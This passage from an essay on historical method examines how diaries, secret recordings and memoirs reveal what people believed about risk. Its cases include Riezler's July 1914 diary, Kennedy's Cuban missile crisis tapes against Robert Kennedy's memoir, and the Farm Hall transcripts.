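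In *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes enlarged their sample of advertisements to 1,448. Of the 39 that took a position between 1989 and 2004, 28 (72 percent) expressed doubt.

The objection about the two companies matters more for inferring private belief than for assigning corporate blame. Before the merger, the advertorials were Mobil's, while most of the internal documents were Exxon's. An Exxon scientist's 1982 estimate is no evidence that a Mobil executive who approved an advertorial in 1997 privately disbelieved it. Supran and Oreskes partly filled this gap with a 1983 status report from Mobil. The report mentioned possible warming of 3 to 6 °F from a doubling of carbon dioxide, noted considerable scientific uncertainty, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. So the information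 was available inside Mobil. They also argue that ExxonMobil inherited "legal and moral responsibility" for both firms, which may be right but doesn't show what Mobil's executives believed.

The study is better evidence of what the companies told different audiences than of what any one person thought. Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's main climate scientist, co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, so the 83 percent in the table reflects his work more than the range of opinion in the company. The study's closest evidence about top executives is a presentation that James Black, an Exxon scientist, gave to the corporation's Management Committee in 1978. He stressed the shortcomings of climate models and then showed a graph of projected warming. The committee's members had therefore heard about the risk by then, but the presentation does not show whether the graph alarmed them or the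 caveats reassured them.

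## Diaries and private notes

Historians value diaries because a good entry is dated, was written within hours of the event, and records what the writer thought before anyone knew the outcome. People also admit things in a diary that they would never put in a memo to the board. If one of the Exxon managers who watched James Black's presentation in 1978 had kept a diary, that evening's entry might show whether the presentation had alarmed him.

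An entry has these advantages only if the author wrote it on the date it bears and nobody altered it afterwards, so historians test a diary before they rely on it. They ask whom the author expected to read it, because someone who plans to publish a diary may leave out fears they would admit in a private one, in order to seem calm or far-sighted. They also ask how long after the event the author wrote the entry. Many diarists write up a busy week on Sunday under each day's date, when they already know how Wednesday's gamble turned out.

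A diary's physical form also affects how easily historians can detect later changes. In a bound notebook, a torn-out page usually leaves a trace and an added passage has to fit the space available. With loose sheets, the author can rewrite a page years later and throw the original away. A gap may mean that somebody removed pages, but diarists also often stop writing when they are busiest, and in a crisis those may be the days when they changed their minds about the danger.

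Editors can change what a diary entry seems to mean by shortening it. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II met his top generals and admirals to discuss a possible European war, and Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller wrote in his diary that the meeting had amounted to "almost 0". Historians disagree about whether those present had decided on a war and postponed it. According to *Revisionists, anti-revisionists, and the world war of documents* (World News Research), Walter Görlitz's edition of the diary printed a truncated text, which suggested that nothing important had happened. In the full entry, Müller notes that the chief of the general staff wanted war "the sooner the better" and complains that the chief did not follow this through by proposing an ultimatum to Russia or France. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) interprets the entry as an expression of dismay at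 the delay.

### Kurt Riezler and the July Crisis

The diary of Kurt Riezler does badly on most of these tests, but historians of the First World War still need it. Riezler was a philosopher and classicist who joined the German Foreign Office and became the closest adviser to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The chancellor's own papers do not survive. Some of his private letters survive among a friend's papers, but Riezler's diary follows him more closely through July 1914. Afflerbach (2008), in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?*, goes slightly too far in calling Riezler's notes the only access to Bethmann's thinking.

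On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, which Russia supported. Russia was allied with France and had a looser understanding with Britain, and contemporaries called the three powers the Entente. On 6 July Bethmann told the Austrian ambassador that Austria could count on Germany's support whatever it decided. He then returned to his country estate and explained his reasons to Riezler at night on the veranda.

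Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes Riezler's diary entries for 7 and 8 July at length. They record that Bethmann feared Russia's growing military power and thought Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Riezler wrote that "an attack on Serbia can lead to world war" and that a general war would overturn all existing conditions however it ended. But Bethmann thought that restraining Austria, Germany's last important ally, might drive it towards the Western powers. He also thought that Germany had a chance of winning if war came from the east over Austria's quarrel, and that the crisis might split the Entente if war did not come. On 14 July Riezler wrote that the chancellor saw the action as "a leap in the dark and as such the most serious duty".

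These entries give a date, an action and an event, but no likelihood, since "can lead" could mean one chance in fifty or one in two. It is also unclear what Bethmann meant by "world war". Jarausch separates a local war between Austria and Serbia, a continental war that drew in Russia and France, and a world war that also drew in Britain. He thinks Bethmann regarded the first two as about equally likely and was prepared to risk either, but found the third unacceptable. This ranking is Jarausch's own reconstruction and appears in none of the entries he quotes. If Bethmann used "world war" in Jarausch's sense, he had recognised that the one outcome he could not accept was possible, but he may have meant any large war, including one he was willing to fight.

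Jarausch calls this policy a calculated risk, a phrase linked to Riezler himself. Early in 1914, Riezler argued in a pseudonymous book that the great powers would no longer fight each other for gain because modern war had become too destructive. He thought a skilful government could exploit the general fear of war by bluffing, but might be unable to retreat if it bluffed too far. In 1966 the historian Andreas Hillgruber suggested that this theory might explain German policy in July. Karl Dietrich Erdmann, who edited the diary, instead used Riezler's notes to portray Bethmann as a fatalist who had remarked as early as 1911 that the people needed a war.

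Afflerbach thinks both readings are right and complement each other. As a bluffer, Bethmann would have expected the other side to back down, and as a fatalist he would have expected war. He could have believed both if he thought a great war unlikely that month but very likely within a few years. He might then have gambled on the crisis because he thought the longer-term danger was greater.

### Bethmann's belief or Riezler's

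Everything Riezler's diary records about Bethmann's views is secondhand. Afflerbach warns that the diary mixes what the chancellor said with Riezler's own reflections, so readers often can't tell whose judgement they are reading. This is worst where the diary agrees with Riezler's book. When the diary describes Bethmann as hoping to split the Entente by frightening it, he may have picked up the idea from Riezler, or Riezler may have read his own theory into a vaguer remark.

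Passages in which Bethmann surprised Riezler are better evidence of what Bethmann believed. On 7 July Riezler wrote that Bethmann's account of Germany's position had quite alarmed him, because he had not thought things were so bad and did not see the secret reports. The gloom is unlikely to have been Riezler's own, since he had just published a book about why great wars had become improbable.

Bethmann was also talking after he had given Austria his promise. He may have weighed all these points beforehand, or he may have put some of them together afterwards to reassure himself and a younger colleague. On 5 July the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, had written that the chancellor seemed to share his doubt that Austria meant its forceful language. This need not contradict the diary, because Falkenhayn was writing about whether Austria would act at all, and the veranda conversation was about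 what might follow if it did. As with Ruth Calder's letter and notebook, the estimates in the two sources may rest on different assumptions.

### The dispute over the July pages

In 1961 Fritz Fischer argued that expansionist aims had guided German policy in the First World War, against a long consensus among German historians that the powers had slid into it unintentionally. Both Fischer's supporters and his opponents hoped that Riezler's diary would prove them right. Riezler's will had forbidden publication, and *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972) credits Erdmann with patiently persuading Riezler's daughter to release the manuscripts. The will is some evidence that the diary is candid, since someone who forbids publication probably isn't writing for the public.

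Erdmann openly opposed Fischer and had announced before publication that the diary proved Fischer wrong. When his edition appeared in 1972, other scholars could not check it because the family kept the papers closed. This looked suspicious, although according to Afflerbach, Erdmann had tried to have the papers opened.

Bernd Sösemann eventually obtained permission to compare the edition with the manuscripts in the German Federal Archives. He accused Erdmann mainly of smoothing over an untidy collection of notebooks and loose sheets, and less of distorting the content. He also pointed to extensive deletions that the edition had not mentioned. The entries for the July Crisis are on loose sheets, and Sösemann doubted that Riezler had written these sheets at the time. He writes in 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt* (2016) that the original version did not survive. Brown (2015), in *Meine Liebe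 Käthe*, reports that Riezler probably rewrote the key entries himself, and that his brother Walter destroyed the pre-war volumes after Riezler's death. Without those volumes, nobody can see how Riezler normally kept his diary before the crisis. Some critics also suspected that Riezler or someone else had removed incriminating material.

Erdmann replied in 1983 that the pages were authentic and gave an explanation of the deletions that Afflerbach finds plausible. Afflerbach wrote the introduction to the 2008 reissue of Erdmann's edition, which may incline him to favor it. The text itself doesn't settle whether the pages are authentic. It contains hopes that events soon disproved, such as a note on 14 July that France, suddenly frightened, might counsel peace in Russia. Someone revising with hindsight might have cut that note as foolish, but would have had good reason to keep it if he wanted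 to defend the chancellor once the war had begun, because it shows that the chancellor's office was hoping for peace.

How much the entries can prove depends heavily on when Riezler wrote them. If he wrote "An attack on Serbia can lead to world war" on the night of the conversation, the line is strong evidence that Bethmann had seen the danger. If he rewrote the page even a month later, he already knew that a world war had followed, and hindsight bias could have led him to remember an early warning.

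Scholars have increasingly accepted the diary, though they still don't quite agree on what it is. Volker Ullrich wrote in 1997 that the doubts about the July notes had mostly proved unfounded, and in 2008 Afflerbach thought the technical objections had faded. The reissue that year reprinted the 1972 text unchanged because it would have been too expensive to revise and reset. Sösemann's critical edition of the disputed entries, *Die "Juli-Krise" im Riezler-Tagebuch*, followed in 2014. Von Bassi's biography *Karl Dietrich Erdmann* (2022) describes the argument over authenticity as still open. Yet even Sösemann thinks the reworked entries give valuable insight into Bethmann's thinking, and World News Research recommends reading them alongside other documents.

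In 2009 the sociologist Günther Roth found Riezler's wartime letters to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, in a Baltimore attic. The main doubt about Riezler's diary is that he may have revised it later, which he could hardly have done with letters he had posted. On 22 August 1914 he told her that the war was "not wanted, but still calculated" and had broken out at the most opportune moment. Brown's translation has the much stronger "precisely calculated", so any argument that depends on the word should be checked against the German. Riezler wrote the letter after the war had begun, in a month when German headquarters felt certain of victory. In 1930, after the defeat, he told the journalist Theodor Wolff that Germany had played a risky game out of fear, and had quite possibly thought it less risky than it was. Both remarks are retrospective accounts of July 1914, and each fits Germany's situation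 when he made it.

The diary also has a gap at a crucial point. On 27 July Riezler noted that he saw the chancellor only for seconds at a time. Jarausch found that he took no notes during the climax of the crisis and summarised it two weeks later, on 15 August. In 1967 the historian Fritz Stern wrote that what incriminated German policy most was the notes' lack of passages documenting Bethmann's efforts for peace. The gap weakens this argument because, by Jarausch's account, Bethmann put serious pressure on Vienna to accept British mediation only at the end of July, when Riezler had stopped writing.

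### Later comments and future readers

Field Marshal Alan Brooke, later Lord Alanbrooke, was the professional head of the British Army from the end of 1941 and wrote his war diary for his wife. On 5 June 1944, the night before the Normandy landings, he wrote that "at the worst" the operation might be "the most ghastly disaster of the whole war". Hindsight cannot have produced that fear, since the landings succeeded. But Brooke was describing how bad a failure would be without giving odds, and he may have thought such a failure quite unlikely.

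In the 1950s Brooke added comments to his diary. In his comment on D-Day, he attributed his unease to the weather and to the confusion that can overtake a complicated landing. He probably did have these worries at the time, but the original entry records only the unease. Elsewhere he regretted his abuse of Churchill and explained that the diary had been a safety valve. Alex Danchev and Daniel Todman's 2001 edition prints the comments separately from the original entries, so readers can always tell which passages he added a decade later. Historians would have had much less to argue about in Riezler's case if he had left a first draft alongside his revision.

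Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, expected the public to read his diary. In 1934 he published a polished version of his entries on the Nazis' rise to power, and in 1936 he sold the party's publisher the right to publish his diaries after his death. He therefore had reasons to appear loyal, shrewd and close to Hitler. The diary is still useful, partly because he could not know which of his forecasts would later embarrass him. On 16 June 1941, six days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he wrote that Hitler expected the campaign to last about four months and that he himself expected less. Some of that may be bravado for future readers. But he almost certainly wrote it before he knew how the campaign would go, because inventing such a wrong forecast afterwards would not have made him look wise.

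Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg in 1914, turned his diaries into memoirs, partly to answer critics who blamed his firm support of Russia for the escalation of the crisis. The book is set out in dated entries, like a diary, but Paléologue knew how the war had ended when he wrote it. Historians therefore have to treat a prediction in the book as retrospective testimony unless it also appears in the original notebook.

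### Moods, arguments, complaints and judgements

Even an entry that its author wrote the same night and never revised may not state what he believed. The words "This will end in disaster" might express a passing mood, an argument he was trying out for the next day's meeting, a complaint about a colleague who had ignored his advice, or a settled judgement reached after weeks of thought.

A good deal of Bethmann's talk on the veranda was rehearsal, since he set out the case for and against backing Austria after he had already backed it. Many of Brooke's entries about Churchill are complaints. He repeatedly wrote that he could hardly bear to work with him, but he continued to do so until the end of the war in Europe.

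Reading several weeks of entries together makes it easier to tell a settled judgement from a passing mood, a complaint about a colleague, or an argument the writer was only trying out. Moods usually lift within days, complaints tend to recur when the writer deals with that colleague again, and trial arguments often disappear after the meeting. A settled judgement is likely to appear on good days as well as bad ones, in different words and in connection with different decisions.

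In Riezler's diary, Chancellor Bethmann's confidence about the crisis rises and falls. On 11 July his plan was for Austria to strike quickly, with friendly gestures to the Entente afterwards, so that "the shock will be weathered". Three days later Riezler recorded the remark about a leap in the dark. On 27 July Bethmann saw a fate beyond human power hanging over Europe, yet Riezler also described him that day as fresh, lively and without anxiety. Bethmann's fear of Russia hardly changes. Riezler recorded it on 7 and 8 July and again on the eve of the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia, when Bethmann doubted that anyone could fend Russia off much longer. The Bavarian ambassador had reported on 4 June, before the assassination, that Bethmann thought Russia was becoming more dangerous. Bethmann's belief that waiting was dangerous therefore looks settled, while his view of how dangerous it was to act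 seems to have shifted with the news.

Repeated claims in a diary are good evidence only if the diarist wrote them on different days. If Riezler rewrote the July pages in one sitting, their agreement about Russia shows only that he was consistent while rewriting them. The ambassador's report doesn't depend on Riezler, so it is more valuable here than another page of the diary.

Counting entries can also mislead, because many people write most when something is bothering them. A manager who mentions a hazard in six entries out of three hundred may have worried only on those six days, or may equally have thought about it every morning and found it too familiar to write down.

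### Notes kept against a colleague

Some private notes look like a diary but are written to build a case against someone. Suppose the surveyor at Calder's reservoir comes to distrust her and starts keeping a dated note of each warning she dismisses. He may write within the hour and record her exact words, because he expects somebody to check. But he leaves out the afternoon when she agreed to one of his surveys, because he wants to convince the board that she is reckless.

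Such a file can be good evidence of what Calder said on particular occasions, but it is poor evidence of how often she took warnings seriously, because the surveyor recorded only the times she didn't. It may also misstate his own view of the slope, since he may have exaggerated the danger to make her conduct look worse. Historians of AI will have to ask whether the journal of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the notes of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are ordinary private records or files of this kind.

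It helps to know when the surveyor began the file. If he opened it the week after Calder passed him over for promotion, his older notebooks are a better guide to what he thought of her and of the hillside. A historian would also compare his notes with the meeting minutes, where someone else chose what to leave out, or with a recording if there was one.

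## Secret recordings compared with later accounts

A secret recording is the best check on a later account of the same meeting. If somebody had hidden a microphone in Ruth Calder's office, the recording would include the afternoon when she agreed to one of the surveyor's surveys, which he left out of his file. It would also date from before the slide, and neither of them would have chosen which remarks to keep. Psychologists have used Richard Nixon's tapes in this way to check the testimony of his lawyer John Dean. But a recording contains only what people said aloud, and people in meetings often keep their fears to themselves or argue for things they doubt.

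### Kennedy's tapes of the missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles that could reach American cities. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers, later called the ExComm, who debated an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. He announced a blockade on 22 October. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he publicly demanded that the United States also withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

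Kennedy recorded many of the ExComm's meetings using microphones hidden in the Cabinet Room wall, which he controlled with a switch at his place at the table. Nobody is sure why he wanted the system. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *White House Tape Recordings*, his secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, recalled that he was enraged after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, when advisers who had supported it in closed meetings claimed to have opposed it. She also said he wanted accurate records for his memoirs.

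Most of the people at the table did not know that President Kennedy was recording them. Sources disagree about whether his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew. The Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings* lists him among the few who knew of the system, but Naftali and Zelikow (2016), in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, find it unclear whether he knew before 1963.

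The president certainly knew he was being recorded. Wiseman (2014), reviewing a book on the tapes, questions their value partly because the president alone controlled the switch. Naftali and Zelikow find no sign that he recorded only flattering moments or made speeches for future listeners. Presidents then owned their papers, so he had no reason to expect that anyone would hear the tapes without his permission. He also couldn't know which positions would look wise later. On the first day he suggested that his public warning against putting missiles in Cuba had helped trap him, and said he should have told the public "that we don't care".

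### *Thirteen Days* against the tapes

Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), was published after his assassination in 1968. It portrays him as a dove who supported a blockade because he could not accept a surprise attack that would kill thousands of Cuban civilians. Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library, began listening to the tapes in 1981 and was the first person outside the ExComm to hear them. He expected them to confirm the memoir. He had worked on Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign and still admired him, so any bias he had should have favoured the book.

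The first recorded meeting changed Stern's mind about Robert Kennedy. Arthur Schlesinger's 1978 biography had called Kennedy "a dove from the start", citing a remark from that day that Schlesinger had found in Kennedy's private papers. Kennedy had said that bombing the missile sites and airports would mean covering most of Cuba, and "you are going to kill an awful lot of people". Stern reports in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that on the tape Kennedy is arguing that bombing would be too weak a response. He thought that if the United States was going to kill that many people and take the blame for it, it should invade. The remark looks like a plea for restraint when read alone, and Schlesinger could not have known otherwise because the tapes were still secret when he wrote.

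That evening Kennedy objected that a blockade would mean sinking Russian ships. According to the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, he then asked whether the country "should just get into it, and get it over with, and take our losses". Later he wondered whether there was some ship they could use as a pretext: "sink the *Maine* again or something". (The *Maine* was an American warship whose unexplained explosion in Havana harbour helped to start the war of 1898 with Spain.)

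The tape also allows another reading of a note Robert Kennedy passed to the president that day, in which he wrote that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt while planning Pearl Harbor. Readers of the memoir have usually taken it as a dig at the advisers who wanted to attack. White, a historian who followed Robert Kennedy's position day by day, thinks Kennedy may have meant it literally, since he was proposing an attack himself.

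Kennedy writes in the memoir that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other single matter. Stern calls this "absolutely false" in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, and finds that morality was not even a main theme. Kennedy did raise it on 18 October, when he said that attacking a small country without warning would be a terrible burden to carry. But he was taking up a point from George Ball, the under secretary of state, who had compared an air strike to Pearl Harbor two days earlier.

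The tapes can't show how long the group spent on morality in those five days, because the advisers also met at the State Department, away from the president's microphones. According to minutes of a meeting on 19 October, which White quotes, Robert Kennedy argued that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition and that thousands of Cubans would die without warning. Stern also studied minutes of the unrecorded meetings, but minutes are a poor guide to how long people talked about anything.

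Stern is less convincing on Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Kennedy writes that by Wednesday 17 October McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate. Stern answers that McNamara continued to call for a full invasion, opposed trading the missiles in Turkey, and on the last Saturday wanted to "really escalate this". But on the evening of 16 October McNamara described a blockade as a middle course between diplomacy and attack, while warning that it had major defects. White credits him with introducing the idea and with leading its supporters at times, although Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued for a blockade more strongly on the 18th. McNamara seems to have supported a blockade as a first step and force if it failed, so Kennedy and Stern can each find some evidence for their accounts.

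Stern also goes too far in saying that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after his brother announced it on 22 October. According to the minutes, Robert favoured a blockade on the 19th, proposed combining it with a possible air strike on the 20th, and suggested on the 21st that they start with it and "play for the breaks". On the 25th he was recorded suggesting that it might be better to bomb the missile base than to confront the Russians at sea. White argues that he first wanted an invasion, came round to the blockade and then wavered. This fits the record better than the memoir, which presents him as consistently a dove, or Stern's account, which presents him as consistently a hawk.

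Robert Kennedy also claims to have suggested that the president answer Khrushchev's first message and ignore the second. In an introduction to the book, McNamara gives him the same credit, and says that he wrote this down before he knew that Kennedy had written an account. But White found that several other advisers had made essentially the same proposal on the morning of 27 October, before Kennedy spoke, and that the president doubted it would work. Kennedy and McNamara may both have absorbed a story that people in their circle had been telling for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be.

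Forgetting probably doesn't explain much of this. When Robert Kennedy drafted the memoir in 1967, he used the transcripts that existed and almost certainly listened to some of the tapes, according to Naftali and Zelikow. Stern thinks Kennedy was protecting his political career, and cites an exchange between Kennedy and Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to the president. After reading an early version, O'Donnell said he had thought Kennedy's brother was president during the crisis. Kennedy reportedly replied, "He's not running, and I am." The story is hearsay, though two of the four people present confirmed it to Stern. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited and completed the book after Kennedy's death, so he may have shaped some of its claims.

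### Whether Robert Kennedy was testing options

In 2019 Matthew Hayes defended Robert Kennedy in a journal article and in *RFK's Secret Role in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published in Scientific American. He argues that Robert Kennedy saw it as his job to press every alternative and to ask the blunt questions that the president could not. On one tape the president whispers to his brother a difficult question to ask the head of the CIA. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that Robert Kennedy's role was to prod people until they found a better answer. The brothers also talked alone throughout the crisis. If Hayes is right, what Robert Kennedy said on 16 October in favor of invasion is poor evidence of what he wanted.

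Hayes also accuses Stern of quoting out of context. Stern's quotation begins "We should just get into it", but Kennedy had first asked whether that "wouldn't be the argument, if you're going to get into it at all". Stern replied in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth* that he had listened to the tape again and that the missing words make no difference. He argues that Kennedy was scoffing at anything short of invasion, and that the remark about the *Maine* soon afterwards confirms this. He adds that Kennedy still held the same position at the end of the crisis, when his last recorded words were that he would like to take Cuba back.

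The missing words matter somewhat because they turn a demand into a conditional argument that, if the United States was going to use force, invasion was better than a strike it might have to repeat in six months. Kennedy could have said this while still hoping to avoid force. A tape of one meeting can't rule that out, since people can argue convincingly for positions they don't hold.

Robert Kennedy's conduct outside the recorded meetings is better evidence of his views. On the afternoon of 16 October, between the two recorded meetings, he chaired a separate meeting on sabotage in Cuba and asked how many Cubans would fight for Fidel Castro, the country's leader, if the United States invaded. The president was absent, so Kennedy wasn't asking a provocative question to help him. Stern also cites a handwritten note, which he dates to the night of 27 October, in which Kennedy told his brother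 that "if we go in we go in hard". The question and the note make it likely that Kennedy seriously favoured invasion on the first day and never gave up the idea of force. They don't show how dangerous he thought an attack would be. Stern says that Kennedy never seemed to connect an attack on Cuba with the possibility of nuclear war, but Kennedy may have seen the connection and thought war less likely if the United States acted at once.

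### What microphones and transcripts miss

The sound on Kennedy's tapes is often poor and listening to them all takes months, so most historians rely on transcripts, which the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* calls "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation". In 1997 Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published the first full set, *The Kennedy Tapes*. Stern (2000) reviewed it and found many errors. On 18 October President Kennedy called nuclear war "the final failure", which the book printed as "the prime failure". The book also had General Maxwell Taylor telling him that Cuba's anti-aircraft missile sites had become operational. Taylor had said that they soon would be, so anyone relying on the book would have been wrong about what Kennedy knew that day.

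Some transcription errors change a speaker's position. Two successive editions had McNamara talking on the night of 27 October about what would happen "if we call off these air strikes tonight". In the History News Network's *Errors Still Afflict the Transcripts of the Kennedy Presidential Recordings*, Stern hears "if we call up these air squadrons tonight". His version makes better sense, because McNamara was urging the president to look firm and nobody had scheduled any strikes for that night. The editors, May and Zelikow, first replied that none of Stern's corrections was very important, but later conceded that they should not have used court reporters for the first drafts. Stern has made mistakes too. He was sure that one of the generals complaining about the blockade was Curtis LeMay, then listened again and agreed with the editors that it was David Shoup.

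The recordings also have gaps. An agent changing reels on 16 October lost about a minute of conversation. More seriously, the president did not record the small meeting late on 27 October at which his closest advisers accepted the secret trade over Turkey. Nobody knows whether he forgot to turn the recorder on or deliberately left it off.

The tapes also show people as they behaved in front of the president. Robert Kennedy observes in his memoir that "personalities change when the President is present", and that even strong men recommend what they think he wants to hear. An adviser who feared nuclear war might have said nothing about it while the generals were calling for bombing. On a tape made on 23 October, when the brothers are alone, the president says he had no choice about the blockade. Robert agrees and says the president would have been impeached otherwise. The National Security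 Archive, which published the exchange, warns that the recording is very poor. Even so, it records a political fear that neither man would have been likely to raise in front of the generals.

People also lie in recorded conversations. On 28 October the president telephoned three of his predecessors and told them that Khrushchev had dropped his demand about Turkey. A historian who had only the recordings of those calls would know exactly what he said, but not that it was false.

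### Farm Hall

Another set of secret British recordings captured a group of scientists as they started to explain their own past. After Germany's defeat, British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of the scientists had worked on uranium during the war, and the Allies wanted to know how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. Early on, Kurt Diebner wondered whether there were microphones in the house. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the group, laughed and said that the British were "not as cute as all that".

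On the evening of 6 August the officer in charge told Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Hahn was shattered and felt personally responsible for the deaths. When he told the others at dinner, Heisenberg said he didn't believe a word of it and suggested the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. The nine o'clock news convinced them. Walther Gerlach, who had run the German project since 1944, behaved like a defeated general, and his colleagues worried that he might harm himself.

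That same night Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's friend and former student, said he believed they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". If they had all wanted Germany to win, he said, they would have succeeded. Hahn answered that he did not believe this, but was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge later called Weizsäcker's claim absurd, saying that he might be speaking for himself but not for all of them. Weizsäcker also predicted that history would remember the Germans for working on a peaceful reactor while the Americans and British made a ghastly weapon.

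Two days later the ten signed a press statement saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. The statement did not claim that they had refused on moral grounds. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), a history based partly on conversations with the physicists, popularized the moral version, portraying German scientists as having followed their consciences. Heisenberg was more careful in his own published account, writing in 1947 that circumstances had spared German physicists the decision whether to try to make bombs.

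Max von Laue was at Farm Hall but had taken no part in the bomb research. In a 1959 letter, he described how the group had worked out its version of events in conversations at the table, led by Weizsäcker, and said he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view. Laue was writing fourteen years later and overstated his case, since the transcripts do contain moral remarks. But the transcripts support his main point, because they show the physicists trying out explanations on one another within hours of hearing about Hiroshima, and some of the men rejected what they heard.

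An explanation that someone first offers after the event may still be true. Heisenberg said that night that he had never thought they would make a bomb, and that at the bottom of his heart he was really glad to be working on a reactor. He also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. By this he meant the nerve to ask for so much when the outcome was so uncertain, rather than a moral objection to the bomb.

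The sharpest dispute is about how well Heisenberg understood the bomb. On 6 August he told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of the rare isotope uranium-235, which is a large overestimate, and that he had never worked out the amount properly because he never thought anyone could separate the pure isotope. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated the transcripts, takes this as evidence that the Germans did not understand how a bomb worked. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose similarly argues that Heisenberg had misjudged the amount since 1940. But Hahn asked him that night why he used to speak of 50 kilograms, and within about a week Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a much better calculation. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), concludes that Heisenberg had known a good deal all along and deliberately let officials believe that a bomb was out of reach.

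A German army report of February 1942 had estimated between 10 and 100 kilograms, so somebody in the project had roughly the right figure. The historian Mark Walker thinks the question of refusal never really arose. By his account, army officials concluded early in 1942 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the physicists agreed. This account fits best with what Heisenberg said on 6 August. If he thought a bomb was out of Germany's reach, he could have been sincerely glad of that without having refused to build one.

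The British listeners transcribed and translated only the passages they thought important and reused the discs, so almost none of the original German survives, and a historian can't check the wording as Stern could check "the final failure". The physicists may also have suspected the microphones more than Heisenberg's joke suggests, and a claim to have refused on moral grounds would have pleased their captors. But Gerlach feared that Germans at home would accuse them of having sabotaged the war effort, which gave the group a reason to insist that a bomb had been impossible.

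### Bohr's unsent letters

In September 1941 Heisenberg visited German-occupied Copenhagen and talked privately with Niels Bohr, his old mentor. After the war he wrote to Jungk that he had asked Bohr whether physicists should work on uranium in wartime, and that Bohr had been too shocked to understand him. Jungk printed part of the letter in his book. Bohr read it in the 1957 Danish edition and drafted several replies to Heisenberg, but never sent them. Bohr's family released the drafts in February 2002, ten years earlier than planned.

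Bohr wrote that Heisenberg's memory was mistaken, and recalled Heisenberg and Weizsäcker saying they were certain Germany would win. He also recalled that Heisenberg gave him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership, and said nothing to suggest he was trying to prevent this.

The drafts are valuable because Bohr was not at Farm Hall, where the physicists worked out their version, and was not writing for the public. But he was writing sixteen years after the conversation, when he knew about Hiroshima and was annoyed by Jungk's book. He insisted that he remembered every word, though most people can't do that even after a week. He may also have misunderstood Heisenberg's purpose, since Heisenberg, expecting the Gestapo to be listening, might have hinted too cautiously for anyone to understand. Heisenberg wrote to his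 wife during the visit about evenings with Bohr, but he would hardly have mentioned a weapon in a letter that a censor might open.

Both men's accounts agree that Heisenberg told Bohr atomic weapons were possible. They disagree about whether he welcomed or feared them, and no one recorded the conversation. The drafts make it harder to believe that he conveyed a moral objection in 1941, but they leave open whether he had one.

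### Arguments, information and odds

Recordings are most useful for showing what people argued and what information they had. The tape of 16 October proves that President Kennedy heard that evening that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, and that analysts had found no evidence of nuclear warheads near the launchers. McNamara also told him that the military chiefs thought the missiles changed the strategic balance "substantially", but that he himself thought they changed it "not at all".

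The people on the tapes seldom say how likely they think a disaster is. McNamara came close when he said it was almost certain that any direct attack on Cuba would bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world, but that response could have been anything from a skirmish to a war over Berlin. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said they had never really believed Khrushchev would fight a general nuclear war over Cuba, but also said they could be "just utterly wrong". McNamara complained that evening that none of them had thought through the consequences of attacking, so some may not yet have had an estimate to give.

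The well-known odds of nuclear war in 1962 come from what people recalled years later. Rusk did give odds at the evening meeting on 16 October, but they were for Castro breaking with Moscow, which he put at "one chance in a hundred, possibly".

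## How memory alters a past judgement of risk

People can be honest and still wrong when they recall, years after a crisis, how likely they had thought it was. Suppose that ten years after the slide an interviewer asks Ruth Calder how likely she had thought it was. She wrote in her notebook at the time that the chance was 5 percent with the reservoir full, but she has since lost the notebook and answers from memory that it was "about one in three".

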